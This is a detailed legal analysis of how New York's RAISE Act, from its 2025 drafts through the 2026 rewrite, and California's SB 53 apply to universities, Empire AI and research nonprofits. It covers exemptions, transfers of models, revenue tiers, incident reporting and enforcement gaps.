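Universities would have had to answer these questions for themselves, because the bill gave no agency the power to write rules on them. A dispute would have reached a court only if the attorney general sued, and the penalty for a first violation could have been as high as $10 million. Some universities would probably have complied in doubtful cases to avoid that risk. Others could have claimed the exemption too broadly without anyone noticing, since they did not have to register or notify the state that they were relying on it.

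The missing definition could have done the most damage if a university had published a model's weights. Researchers in many fields share their data and code so that others can check their work, and a university could reasonably have described a public release as part of its research. If a court had agreed, the university could have posted a frontier model's weights without testing the model first. A company releasing the same model would have had to publish a protocol, install safeguards and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk.

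Where the exemption applied, it covered every duty in the bill, including incident reporting. If thieves had stolen the weights of a university's research model, the university would not have had to tell the state. The bill defined critical harm as harm from "a large developer's" use, storage or release of a model, so deaths caused by an exempt university's model would not have counted. Other laws, such as negligence law, would still have applied.

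### The duty to publish a protocol before training

The March text exempted universities a second time, from a duty that legislators later removed. A large developer was someone who had already trained a frontier model, so a company training its first one would otherwise have had no duties until the model was finished. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it, therefore required anyone starting a training run that would make them a large developer to first write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general. This early protocol had to cover cybersecurity and ways of reducing the risk of critical harm, but it could omit the procedures for testing the model.

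The main exemption established only that universities were not large developers, so it could not have protected them from this duty, which applied to people who were not yet large developers. The drafters therefore repeated the exemption inside the duty, again using "to the extent" and "academic research". That test applied before training, so a university that began a run as research and later found a commercial use for the model would not have owed the early protocol.

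The New York State Senate's middle version, S6953-A, kept both the duty and the exemption but no longer required publication. Developers would have sent the protocol only to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Six days later, S6953-B dropped the duty. Legislators also removed the word "creation" from the definition of critical harm, which left only a developer's use, storage or release of a model.

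The removal changed nothing for universities doing research. It helped companies and independent nonprofits training their first frontier model, but the benefit to research was small, since anyone planning a $100 million training run could afford to write down how they would protect the model. The harm to safety was probably larger, because thieves can take a model's weights before it is deployed, and the final bill did not require a first-time developer to have a protocol until deployment.

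### Selling or licensing a university's model

Universities often leave it to companies to turn their research into products. The bill's transfer clause applied only when a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights. The recipient then became the large developer and took on the bill's duties.

If Columbia had trained a frontier model for research and assigned it outright to a start-up founded by two of its professors, the start-up would have become a large developer, even though it had trained nothing and spent nothing on computing. This was sensible, because the start-up would have controlled the model. The clause covered a transfer by any "person", which suggests that it would have applied even though Columbia's own research was exempt.

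Universities more commonly license their technology, keeping ownership, collecting royalties and reserving the right to keep using it in research and teaching. For inventions made with federal grants, a university generally cannot assign its rights without the funding agency's approval, although that rule concerns patentable inventions and may not extend to model weights. If Columbia had licensed its model to the start-up, even exclusively, it would have retained some rights and the clause would not have applied. The clause might not have covered an assignment either if the contract let the professors keep studying the model, because the seller had to retain "none" of the rights.

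The start-up would then have had no duties under the bill, since it had not trained a frontier model. Columbia might have had them instead, because licensing a model for royalties makes it available for someone else to use, which counted as deployment, and is hard to describe as academic research. On this reading, the university would have had to publish a protocol and assess the risk before handing over the model, and then report incidents involving a product that another organization ran. But universities often regard technology transfer as part of their academic mission. If a court had accepted that view, neither Columbia nor the start-up would have had these duties, and a commercial frontier model could have gone on sale without a protocol.

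A company that downloaded a model from a university's website would have been in an even better position. The university would have transferred no exclusive rights and could have defended the release as research. The company could have built a product on the model without becoming a large developer, unless it also spent enough training its own frontier models to qualify as one.

The two earlier versions of the bill had a rule that might have applied to some of these arrangements. It required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated organizations jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and would otherwise have frustrated recovery. The rule could have applied to a university that set up a company mainly to escape the bill, but not to one that licensed a model for the usual reasons. Legislators removed the rule on 9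 June.

### The sponsors' reasons and the opponents' objection

The sponsors' public statements around the vote focused on companies. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) said the bill applied only to the largest AI companies, those that had spent more than $100 million on computing. He did not mention universities. Bores told the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that the bill largely repeated safety commitments big technology companies had already made voluntarily, and that he considered it consistent with the state's other work on AI, including Empire AI (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*).

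Neither statement gives a reason for the exemption, but Bores's comments suggest two. The voluntary commitments came from companies, so there was little need for a bill meant to hold companies to them to cover universities. The state was also paying for academic computing through Empire AI and would have gained little by making the resulting research more expensive. The dispute over SB 1047 may also have contributed. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* traces the RAISE Act to lessons from SB 1047, and an explicit exemption was an easy way to answer the charge that such laws regulate universities. The exemption did not address the other academic complaint, which was about the supply of open-weight models.

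The R Street letter used the exemption to argue against the whole bill. The groups behind it supported Empire AI, but they asked why any model should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous, and they concluded that the exemption amounted to an admission that the regulation was unnecessary. This is a good question, because the bill would have let a university release a model that a company could not. But their conclusion does not follow, because legislators can believe that a risk is real and still leave out developers that seem unlikely to create it, as the bill already did for everyone below its thresholds. The objection would be stronger if universities could train models as powerful as the companies' models.

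## New York's RAISE Act as rewritten in March 2026

When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, six months after it passed, she and the legislature had already agreed to replace nearly all of it. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 no longer bans the release of dangerous models, and most of its duties match California's. It still exempts academic research, but the exemption covers fewer universities than it did in June 2025, and arguably fewer kinds of research. It now also covers Empire AI, the state-backed computing consortium.

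### From signature to rewrite

In August 2025, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying effort to persuade Hochul to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). She chose to rewrite it instead. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had seen her draft, reported that it replaced the legislature's text with wording almost identical to SB 53.

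Hochul signed the June text eight days after that story appeared, on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes, as Davis Polk explains. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the bill's treatment of large models lacked "adequate specificity". For the next three months, the signed text did not reliably show what the law would be. Mondaq pointed out that it still allowed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, while Hochul's press release gave figures of $1 million and $3 million.

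The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (identical to the New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*), repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It moved the effective date from 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after the original act became law, to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the June text was therefore in force for about a week.

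SB 53 has no academic exemption, so New York's negotiators must have kept or added one deliberately. Hochul probably had her own reason to want the exemption. She launched Empire AI in April 2024, and its members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems (Empire AI, 2025).

### The AI Alliance's letter and advertisements

The AI Alliance is an association of technology companies, including Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, as well as universities and other research bodies. In a letter of 10 June 2025, two days before the final vote, the AI Alliance (2025) urged the leaders of both houses not to advance the bill.

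The Alliance mainly argued that companies would stop releasing open-weight models in New York if they had to assess and prevent later misuse, because developers cannot predict what people will do with a model after downloading it. Start-ups would then have to pay for models they could otherwise get for free, or use worse ones. The Alliance also called the number of training operations a poor measure of risk, because smaller models were catching up with larger ones. It did not mention that the bill also had a $100 million cost test.

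In the letter, the Alliance did not mention the academic exemption, which was in every version of the bill, or claim that the bill would burden universities directly. It referred to academic experts only in the opening sentence, among the people it said it was speaking for. The Alliance made its complaint only on behalf of businesses, although a university laboratory that depends on open-weight models could have made the same complaint as a start-up, and academics had done so over SB 1047.

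The Alliance's advertisements began on 23 November, while the bill was on Hochul's desk. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* in The Verge, used Meta's public ad library to estimate that they cost between $17,000 and $25,000. They may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements were about employment rather than research. They ran under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" and warned of harm to an industry with 400,000 jobs in the state.

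The advertisements were a small part of the opposition, so they are unlikely to explain much of the rewrite. San Francisco Public Press describes the wider effort in New York and California as a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign funded by California technology interests.

Field named nine universities and engineering schools among the Alliance's members: New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, Penn Engineering and Yale Engineering. She asked whether they knew they had been part of the campaign. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern responded but did not comment before publication. Field described their involvement as inadvertent. Her reporting shows that the universities belonged to an association that opposed the bill, but not that any of them decided to oppose it.

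The June text posed little risk to any of the nine universities as developers, because it exempted academic research at accredited universities anywhere. The 2026 exemption covers only institutions in New York, which left most of the nine worse off, since only New York University and Cornell have their main campuses in the state.

### An exception to the whole article

The June text excluded universities from the definition of a large developer. The current exemption is section 1426 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026), which begins "Nothing in this article shall apply to" and then lists the exempt bodies.

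This change was useful because the 2026 text places duties on frontier developers with less revenue as well as on large ones. The June text placed duties only on large developers, so excluding universities from that category was enough. If the drafters had only excluded universities from the 2026 definition of a large frontier developer, a university would still have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Section 1426 removes every duty in the article, including any that the legislature adds later. This wording also avoids the need for a second exemption, which the March 2025 bill had required for a duty on first-time developers.

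The change may let the public report incidents involving an exempt university's model. Under the June text, deaths caused by such a model were not "critical harm", because the definition required a large developer's involvement. Under the 2026 text, a university that trains a frontier model still appears to meet the definition of a frontier developer, even though it has no duties, and the state must let the public report critical safety incidents. A graduate student at Columbia could therefore report that the university's model had injured someone, and the state could review the report. Columbia could argue that the words "nothing in this article" exempt it from the definitions too, but either way it would not have to file a report itself.

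The exemption also matters less than it did. The 2025 version would have let a university release a model that a company had to withhold as too dangerous, which was the main strength of the R Street coalition's objection. The rewritten law does not bar anyone from releasing a model, so the exemption now spares a university from publishing documents and reporting incidents.

If Columbia sold access to a frontier model it had trained for research, its revenue would immediately put it in the stricter tier, and it would need a full frontier AI framework for the commercial work.

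Affiliates' revenue also counts. If Columbia controlled a ten-person company that trained a frontier model, the company would probably be a large frontier developer. Columbia's exemption would not help the company, because it is not a college and most of Columbia's revenue does not come from AI research.

### Universities "in New York state"

Like the June text, the 2026 law can apply to a university with no campus in New York if its model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

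If the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a frontier model and posted its weights online, New Yorkers could download it, so MIT would have deployed it in the state. Because MIT has well over $500 million in revenue, it would have the same obligations as a large company, including publishing a framework and paying a share of the state's costs in running the law. Columbia would have none of these obligations if it did the same as part of its academic research. Massachusetts has no frontier AI law, so New York's would be the only state law of this kind to affect MIT's work, unless people also used the model in California or Illinois.

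MIT would be outside New York's law if it kept the model on its own machines in Massachusetts. Giving the model to Columbia mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it, so MIT would not owe a transparency report. But the model would then be operating in New York, which is enough to bring it within the law's scope, and MIT might need a framework for it. A joint project with Columbia would have a similar problem, because Columbia's exemption does not extend to its partner.

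The wording is unclear about universities with campuses in more than one state. A Boston university with a branch in Manhattan could argue that it is a university "in New York state" and that all its research is exempt, including work in Boston. The state could respond that the phrase covers only universities with their main campus in New York, or that only the branch qualifies. Accreditors usually review an institution and its branches as a whole, so it would be awkward to treat the Manhattan branch as a separate university. But the legislature is unlikely to have intended to let an out-of-state university exempt all its research by renting a few classrooms in the city.

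New York universities with campuses elsewhere have a better case for exemption. The clause specifies where the university must be but not where the research must take place. A frontier model trained by researchers at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, for example, would seem to qualify.

The preference for local universities could also expose the exemption to a constitutional challenge. Federal courts generally disapprove of state laws that favor in-state organizations over out-of-state competitors, and nonprofits can rely on this principle. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down a Maine property tax exemption that disfavored charities serving mainly people from other states. MIT could argue that New York's exemption similarly disfavors out-of-state universities. New York could reply that it funds and supervises its own universities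 and knows more about them. If MIT won, a court would have to either extend the exemption to all universities or remove it for everyone.

### Research "regarding artificial intelligence models"

The June text exempted "academic research" without naming a subject, while the 2026 text requires the research to be "regarding artificial intelligence models". Neither version defines academic research, and both exemptions apply only "to the extent" that a university is doing it, so it is still unclear how they treat company funding and public releases.

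The exemption most clearly covers a computer science department that trains a frontier model to study how such models learn or fail. New York's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, would also clearly qualify if it trained one. The center will use Empire AI's computers, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). It would not need the exemption to test models that companies had trained, because testing a model does not make anyone a frontier developer.

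Chemists who use a frontier model to look for new catalysts are in a weaker position than they were in 2025. Their work is plainly academic research, but its subject is catalysts rather than AI. A court could read "regarding" broadly and accept any research in which an AI model is central. It could instead reason that the legislature must have added the phrase to exclude some research.

If the narrow reading prevailed, a university that trained a frontier model would be exempt while its computer scientists studied the model, but not while its chemists used it. The chemists' use would not require a transparency report, because the 2026 text counts a model as deployed only when a third party receives it. But a university with more than $500 million in revenue would need a framework covering the risks of internal use and would have to send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks,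 normally every three months.

The rewrite limited the law to general-purpose models, so specialized scientific models, such as those that only predict the weather, no longer need the exemption. The narrower exemption therefore matters mainly for scientists who use general-purpose models in other fields.

### Empire AI

Section 1426 also exempts "the Empire AI consortium or the institute", using definitions from an older statute. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the consortium as a not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages the institute, and the institute as a state-owned research and computing facility at the University at Buffalo.

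This exemption does not depend on what Empire AI does, so the consortium would still be exempt if its own staff trained a frontier model and sold access to banks. Under the 2024 statute, the institute's purpose is to promote responsible research and development in the public interest. A plaintiff might cite that purpose to challenge a commercial venture, but section 1426 does not make the exemption depend on it.

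Businesses could well use Empire AI's supercomputers commercially. *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II* requires an annual report that counts the small businesses with access to them. Empire AI's exemption would not cover a business that trained its own frontier model there. The RAISE Act does not regulate computing providers, so Empire AI would owe no duties for renting out the machines even without the exemption. The exemption therefore matters only if Empire AI trains a frontier model itself.

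The exemption for the Empire AI consortium could be useful to members that are not colleges. The Flatiron Institute in Manhattan is a member, but membership does not exempt it. If its scientists trained a frontier model on the consortium's computers, Flatiron would be a frontier developer. If the consortium trained the model for them, Flatiron could argue that the consortium was the developer and that nobody owed any duties. The state could reply that the two had trained the model as a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase that the 2026 text keeps in its definition of a person. Limiting the consortium's exemption to non-commercial research would have removed much of the incentive to arrange projects this way.

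### Buying a model from a university

Under the June text, a company that bought all rights to a university's frontier model became a large developer. The chapter amendment has no equivalent clause. Its only rule on transfers requires a large frontier developer to renew its registration when a model changes owners.

A start-up that buys Columbia's research model could therefore have no obligations under the Act, but Columbia probably would have some when it sells the model. A sale is a deployment and is hard to describe as research regarding AI models, so Columbia would have to publish a transparency report and, because of its revenue, include summaries of its risk assessments.

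Responsibility would be much less clear after the sale. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its" frontier models. Columbia could say the model was no longer its own, and the start-up could say it was not a frontier developer. If someone then used the model to help carry out a deadly attack, it is possible that neither would have to tell the state.

One of the 2026 penalty provisions probably does not cover the start-up, even though it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without registering. The law does not define "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to register.

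### What a small nonprofit still has to do

Independent nonprofits gained more from the rewrite than universities did. These nonprofits still have no exemption, but those with $500 million or less in revenue no longer have the same duties as the largest companies.

| Duty under the 2026 text | Nonprofit with $40 million in revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on deploying a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
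| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No | Yes |
| Register and pay a share of the state's costs | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty under section 1427, first and later violations | None | $1 million and $3 million |

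The transparency report should take little work. A small institute can include the required facts in a model card, the short description that developers commonly publish with a model. If the institute removes anything to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must explain the omission as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

Incident reporting could be harder for a small staff, because the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as the institute learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The deadline was also 72 hours in the June text, although Field wrote that Hochul had lengthened it.

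The more important change was to the kinds of incident that must be reported. San Francisco Public Press criticized New York for copying 12 lines of California's law and turning an early warning system into a record of disasters. This criticism is mostly right. Under the June text, the institute might have had to report the theft of its model weights even if nobody was hurt. Now the only incident it must report before any harm occurs is dangerous deception by the model itself.

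An institute that ignored these duties would break the law but would not face a civil penalty under it. Section 1427 lets the attorney general seek penalties where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The quoted phrase applies to all four violations, so a smaller developer can commit the first three without any penalty. The separate fines of $1,000 a day are for violating registration requirements, which do not apply to smaller developers. The act also does not let injured people sue over violations.

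Other laws may partly fill this gap. The chapter amendment preserves duties under other laws, and New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek court orders against repeated illegal acts in the conduct of business. The attorney general also supervises charities. But a single failure to report an incident might not count as repeated illegality, and a research institute could argue that its work was not business. The state would therefore rely largely on the institute's good faith, even for reports of deadly incidents.

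The $500 million revenue threshold may also be hard to apply to nonprofits, because the act does not define gross revenue. The Simons Foundation runs the Flatiron Institute, so the foundation's revenue would count toward the threshold. If investment gains also counted, a foundation with a large endowment might cross the threshold in a good year for its investments. It could then have to publish a framework the following year and return to the basic duties the year after.

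### The new oversight office and its power to make rules

The chapter amendment created an office to carry out the act within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Hochul had proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). On 21 September, she announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

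The office opened registration for large frontier developers on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither that article nor Spangler's mentions a proposed regulation.

The office may write rules to implement the act "as needed", but does not have to. It could use this power to define academic research, or to decide whether a Boston university with a Manhattan branch is "in New York state". It could also require frontier developers to publish or report more information, which might give a small nonprofit more duties. It could not impose those requirements on exempt research, because section 1426 overrides the rulemaking section along with the rest of the article.

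Without such rules, universities will still have to interpret the exemption themselves. The office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered, but it might never learn that an exempt university had trained a frontier model. From January 2028, the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the act.

Hochul said in September that the state could investigate an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. The office's express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need new legislation. Section 1426 would exempt university research and Empire AI from that mandate if the legislature put it in the same article as the RAISE Act, but a separate law would exempt them only if the legislature added a new exemption.

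## California's SB 53, which has no exemption for universities

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or non-commercial research. A developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used to train a model and on its gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A university with more than $500 million in revenue would therefore have the same duties as Google if it trained a frontier model. New York's legislators copied most of their rewritten law from SB 53 but took the academic exemption from their own earlier bill.

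The law mentions universities elsewhere, but none of these mentions changes what a university must do if it trains a frontier model. The legislature praised universities in its findings, gave academic institutions and national laboratories four of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute, and told the state to consult academics when it reviews the law's definitions.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

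Only a "person" can be a frontier developer under SB 53, which does not define the word. A private university such as Stanford is clearly a person, but the status of public universities is uncertain, as it is in New York and Illinois.

The University of California would be unwise to rely on being outside SB 53. It could argue that it is by citing *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), in which the California Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" under a law against false claims for public money. It could also cite the autonomy that the state constitution gives it. But California courts have accepted that general public safety laws can bind the university as they bind private organizations, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

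The missing definition also leaves a gap for joint projects. SB 1047 counted a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, and SB 53 does not. Suppose three universities trained a model together and each supplied 4 × 10^25 operations. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model, but no single university would have supplied enough to be a frontier developer. The state could argue that the three had formed an association that was itself the developer, and this argument would be stronger if they had set up a separate legal body to run the project.

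SB 53 could exempt some research in practice because it does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under a contract with the US Department of Energy. If that contract barred the university from disclosing a frontier model trained there, the university would not have to publish a transparency report about it. An ordinary research grant that allows disclosure would create no conflict. The clause would also cover a defense company with a similar contract, because it depends on the contract's terms rather than on whether the work is academic.

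### Which duties apply, and who can enforce them

| Duty | Who owes it | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts | Every frontier developer | Civil penalty, against large developers only |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Civil penalty, against large developers only |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Civil penalty, against large developers only |
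| Let safety staff report dangers, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer | Lawsuit, against any frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
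| Provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers | Lawsuit |

Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. As in New York, a research institute with $40 million in revenue could fail to report a deadly incident without facing this penalty.

SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general might instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. The institute could answer that research is not a business practice, and that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large developers.

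The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce against a small institute. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the organization. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the institute must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the institute to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

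Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A paid university researcher who tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities would qualify. A doctoral student on a fellowship might not qualify, because the student may not be an employee, and a visiting professor paid by another university probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

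Earlier versions of the bill would have given academics more protection when they worked with companies. By July 2025, the bill protected contractors and unpaid advisers and barred large developers from using contracts to stop outside organizations from reporting catastrophic risks. A university laboratory hired to test a company's model could have relied on both rules. The September amendments removed them, so such a laboratory now has less protection than the company's own safety staff.

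### Sharing a model with outside researchers

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing it mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

Suppose Stanford trained a frontier model and Berkeley researchers wanted to work with it:

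- If they tested whether it could help someone make a pathogen, Stanford would not be deploying it, because the work is evaluation.
- If they used it to analyze genetic data, Stanford would be deploying it.
- If they studied its internal calculations to learn how such models store facts, the answer would be uncertain. Stanford could call this evaluation, but the researchers would be studying models in general more than judging this one.

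Illinois resolves the last case by also excluding research. In California, a cautious university would publish the report, which should also cover later sharing unless the university substantially modifies the model.

If Stanford posted the weights for anyone to download, it would almost certainly be deploying the model, because it could not show that the release was mainly for evaluation.

Stanford would not have to publish a transparency report if only its own employees used the model. But it would still need a framework because of its revenue, even if it never released the model.

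The exclusion for evaluation also helps academics who study companies' models. A company can give a university laboratory early access for safety testing before publishing its transparency report.

### What gross revenue measures

SB 53 does not define gross revenue or limit it to commercial income. A university with $2 billion in revenue would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model, even if it had never sold an AI product. An AI company with $400 million in sales that trained an identical model would have only the basic duties.

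Revenue is a rough guide to whether an organization can afford to comply. A large university already has lawyers and security staff, and writing a framework would cost little compared with training a frontier model. But revenue overstates what a university can spend on compliance, because much of it comes with conditions, such as a cancer research grant that cannot pay for AI risk assessments.

Counting affiliates' revenue adds to the problem. A research institute with $40 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if a university with $2 billion in revenue controls it, but not if it is independent. Donated goods and services may also count, because accounting rules often treat them as revenue. A company's gift of $150 million in computing could raise the institute's revenue from $40 million to $190 million, though an independent institute would still be well below the threshold.

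The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, but many universities end their fiscal year in the summer. A university with revenue near $500 million might have to recalculate it by calendar year to find out which duties it owed, and those duties could change from year to year.

### The California report's warning about company size

Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy after vetoing SB 1047. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the best-known academic critic of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill, but Wiener based much of SB 53 on it.

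The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, quotes the report's advice on thresholds. The report agreed with earlier researchers that no single measure would suit every policy, because AI systems present different risks. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations but lets regulators consider other evidence, such as the model's abilities and number of users. It also urged policymakers to create ways to change both the threshold values and the measures.

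The report was more critical of thresholds based on the developer. It called generic ones "generally undesirable" for two reasons. Small organizations can build powerful and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. A threshold based on a whole company may also cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because it does not separate their AI work from the rest of their business.

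The reasoning in the passages quoted in the committee's analysis applies to universities and nonprofits, although the passages mention neither. A small nonprofit that built a dangerous model could owe few duties, and a large university with a minor AI program could owe all of them.

SB 53 only partly addresses these concerns. Its revenue threshold applies only to organizations that train a frontier model, so a supermarket chain that only uses AI is unaffected. Small developers that cross the computing threshold still have some duties. The law also does not separate a university's AI work from its hospitals and teaching, which is the problem the report described.

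The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations used the report to oppose the revenue threshold. In a letter that the committee quoted, they argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Removing the threshold would have been worse for independent nonprofits, which could have owed the same duties as the largest companies.

### From a cost test to two tiers

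Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a short statement of intent. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show how the bill's coverage changed. The table applies each version to three institutions that have each trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.

| Version | Test for coverage | Nonprofit with $40 million in revenue | University with $300 million | University with $2 billion |
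|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Compute cost of at least $100 million | Whistleblower rules only | Whistleblower rules only | Whistleblower rules only |
| 8 July | More than 10^26 operations | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| 17 July | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | None | All duties | All duties |
| 2 September | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None | None | All duties |
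| 5 September and final | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The cost test in the February text used market prices for cloud computing, as SB 1047 had. The text contained only whistleblower rules and the plan for CalCompute, so a university that met the test would have had few obligations.

The July text added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, and replaced the cost test with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature's findings in that version stated that the threshold would cover only developers spending "hundreds of millions of dollars". That was doubtful, because 10^26 operations cost about $56 million on the chip in the earlier examples at $2 an hour, so a nonprofit with one large grant might have crossed the threshold. Nine days later, legislators removed the finding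 and added the revenue test.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the 16 July hearing, states that the revenue test was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The test helped small nonprofits equally, though the committee gave no sign of having considered them. It did not help universities with $2 billion in revenue.

In September, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, one of several changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. Three days later, they created the two tiers. The committee explained that every frontier developer should meet a minimum standard and that better-resourced developers should have stricter duties. The committee described the recent amendments as narrowing the bill, but the two-tier amendment restored duties for small nonprofits, which had had no duties since 17 July. It also began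 counting affiliates' revenue, which could move a small institute controlled by a large university into the stricter tier.

Another amendment of 5 September would help a large university that trained a frontier model. Under the earlier text, a developer that had trained one model above the threshold also had duties for its smaller foundation models. Its protocol had to explain why any of them were left out, and the developer had to report incidents involving any of them. Since a university may have dozens of laboratories building small models, training one frontier model could have created paperwork across the campus. The final text limits these duties to frontier models, but the whistleblower rules still cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models.

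The changes to penalties were less favorable. Under the July text, an unintentional violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a developer had 30 days to correct a first such violation. The most serious repeated violations carried penalties of up to $10 million. The final law lowers the overall maximum to $1 million but has no separate limit for minor violations and no period to correct them. Because the penalty depends on severity, a court would probably impose much less than the maximum on a university that published a document late, but the amount would be up to the court.

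### What universities asked for

The legislative record does not show any university asking for an exemption. The committee's September analysis lists the University of California among the bill's supporters and no university among its opponents. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI (a Berkeley research group) and a laboratory at New York University as supporters. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) mentions the University of California only as a possible home for CalCompute.

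Neither Assembly committee gave a reason for leaving out an exemption. The September analysis compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which had already passed with an academic exemption. It covers the two bills' reporting deadlines, penalties and methods of updating definitions, but not the exemption.

Wiener's office said the bill applied only to "AI companies" that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This suggests that the drafters did not expect the bill to affect universities, but the office's description is inaccurate because the text applies to any person. The bill's sponsors similarly wrote that it would impose no burden on smaller companies. That was true of the version with a single revenue threshold, but the final text gives small frontier developers some duties.

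Universities had less reason to object to SB 53 than to SB 1047 in 2024. The main academic complaint about SB 1047 was that it would lead companies to withhold open-weight models. SB 53 gives them much less reason to do so, because it does not ban the release of dangerous models or require companies to put safeguards in models that others may modify. The University of California also stood to gain from CalCompute, which the law says should be within the university if possible.

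The University of California's support is weak evidence that it approved of the final duties, because the two tiers appeared only a week before the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair said at the 11 September hearing that the bill had returned to the committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. The committee warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

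### The Department of Technology's yearly review

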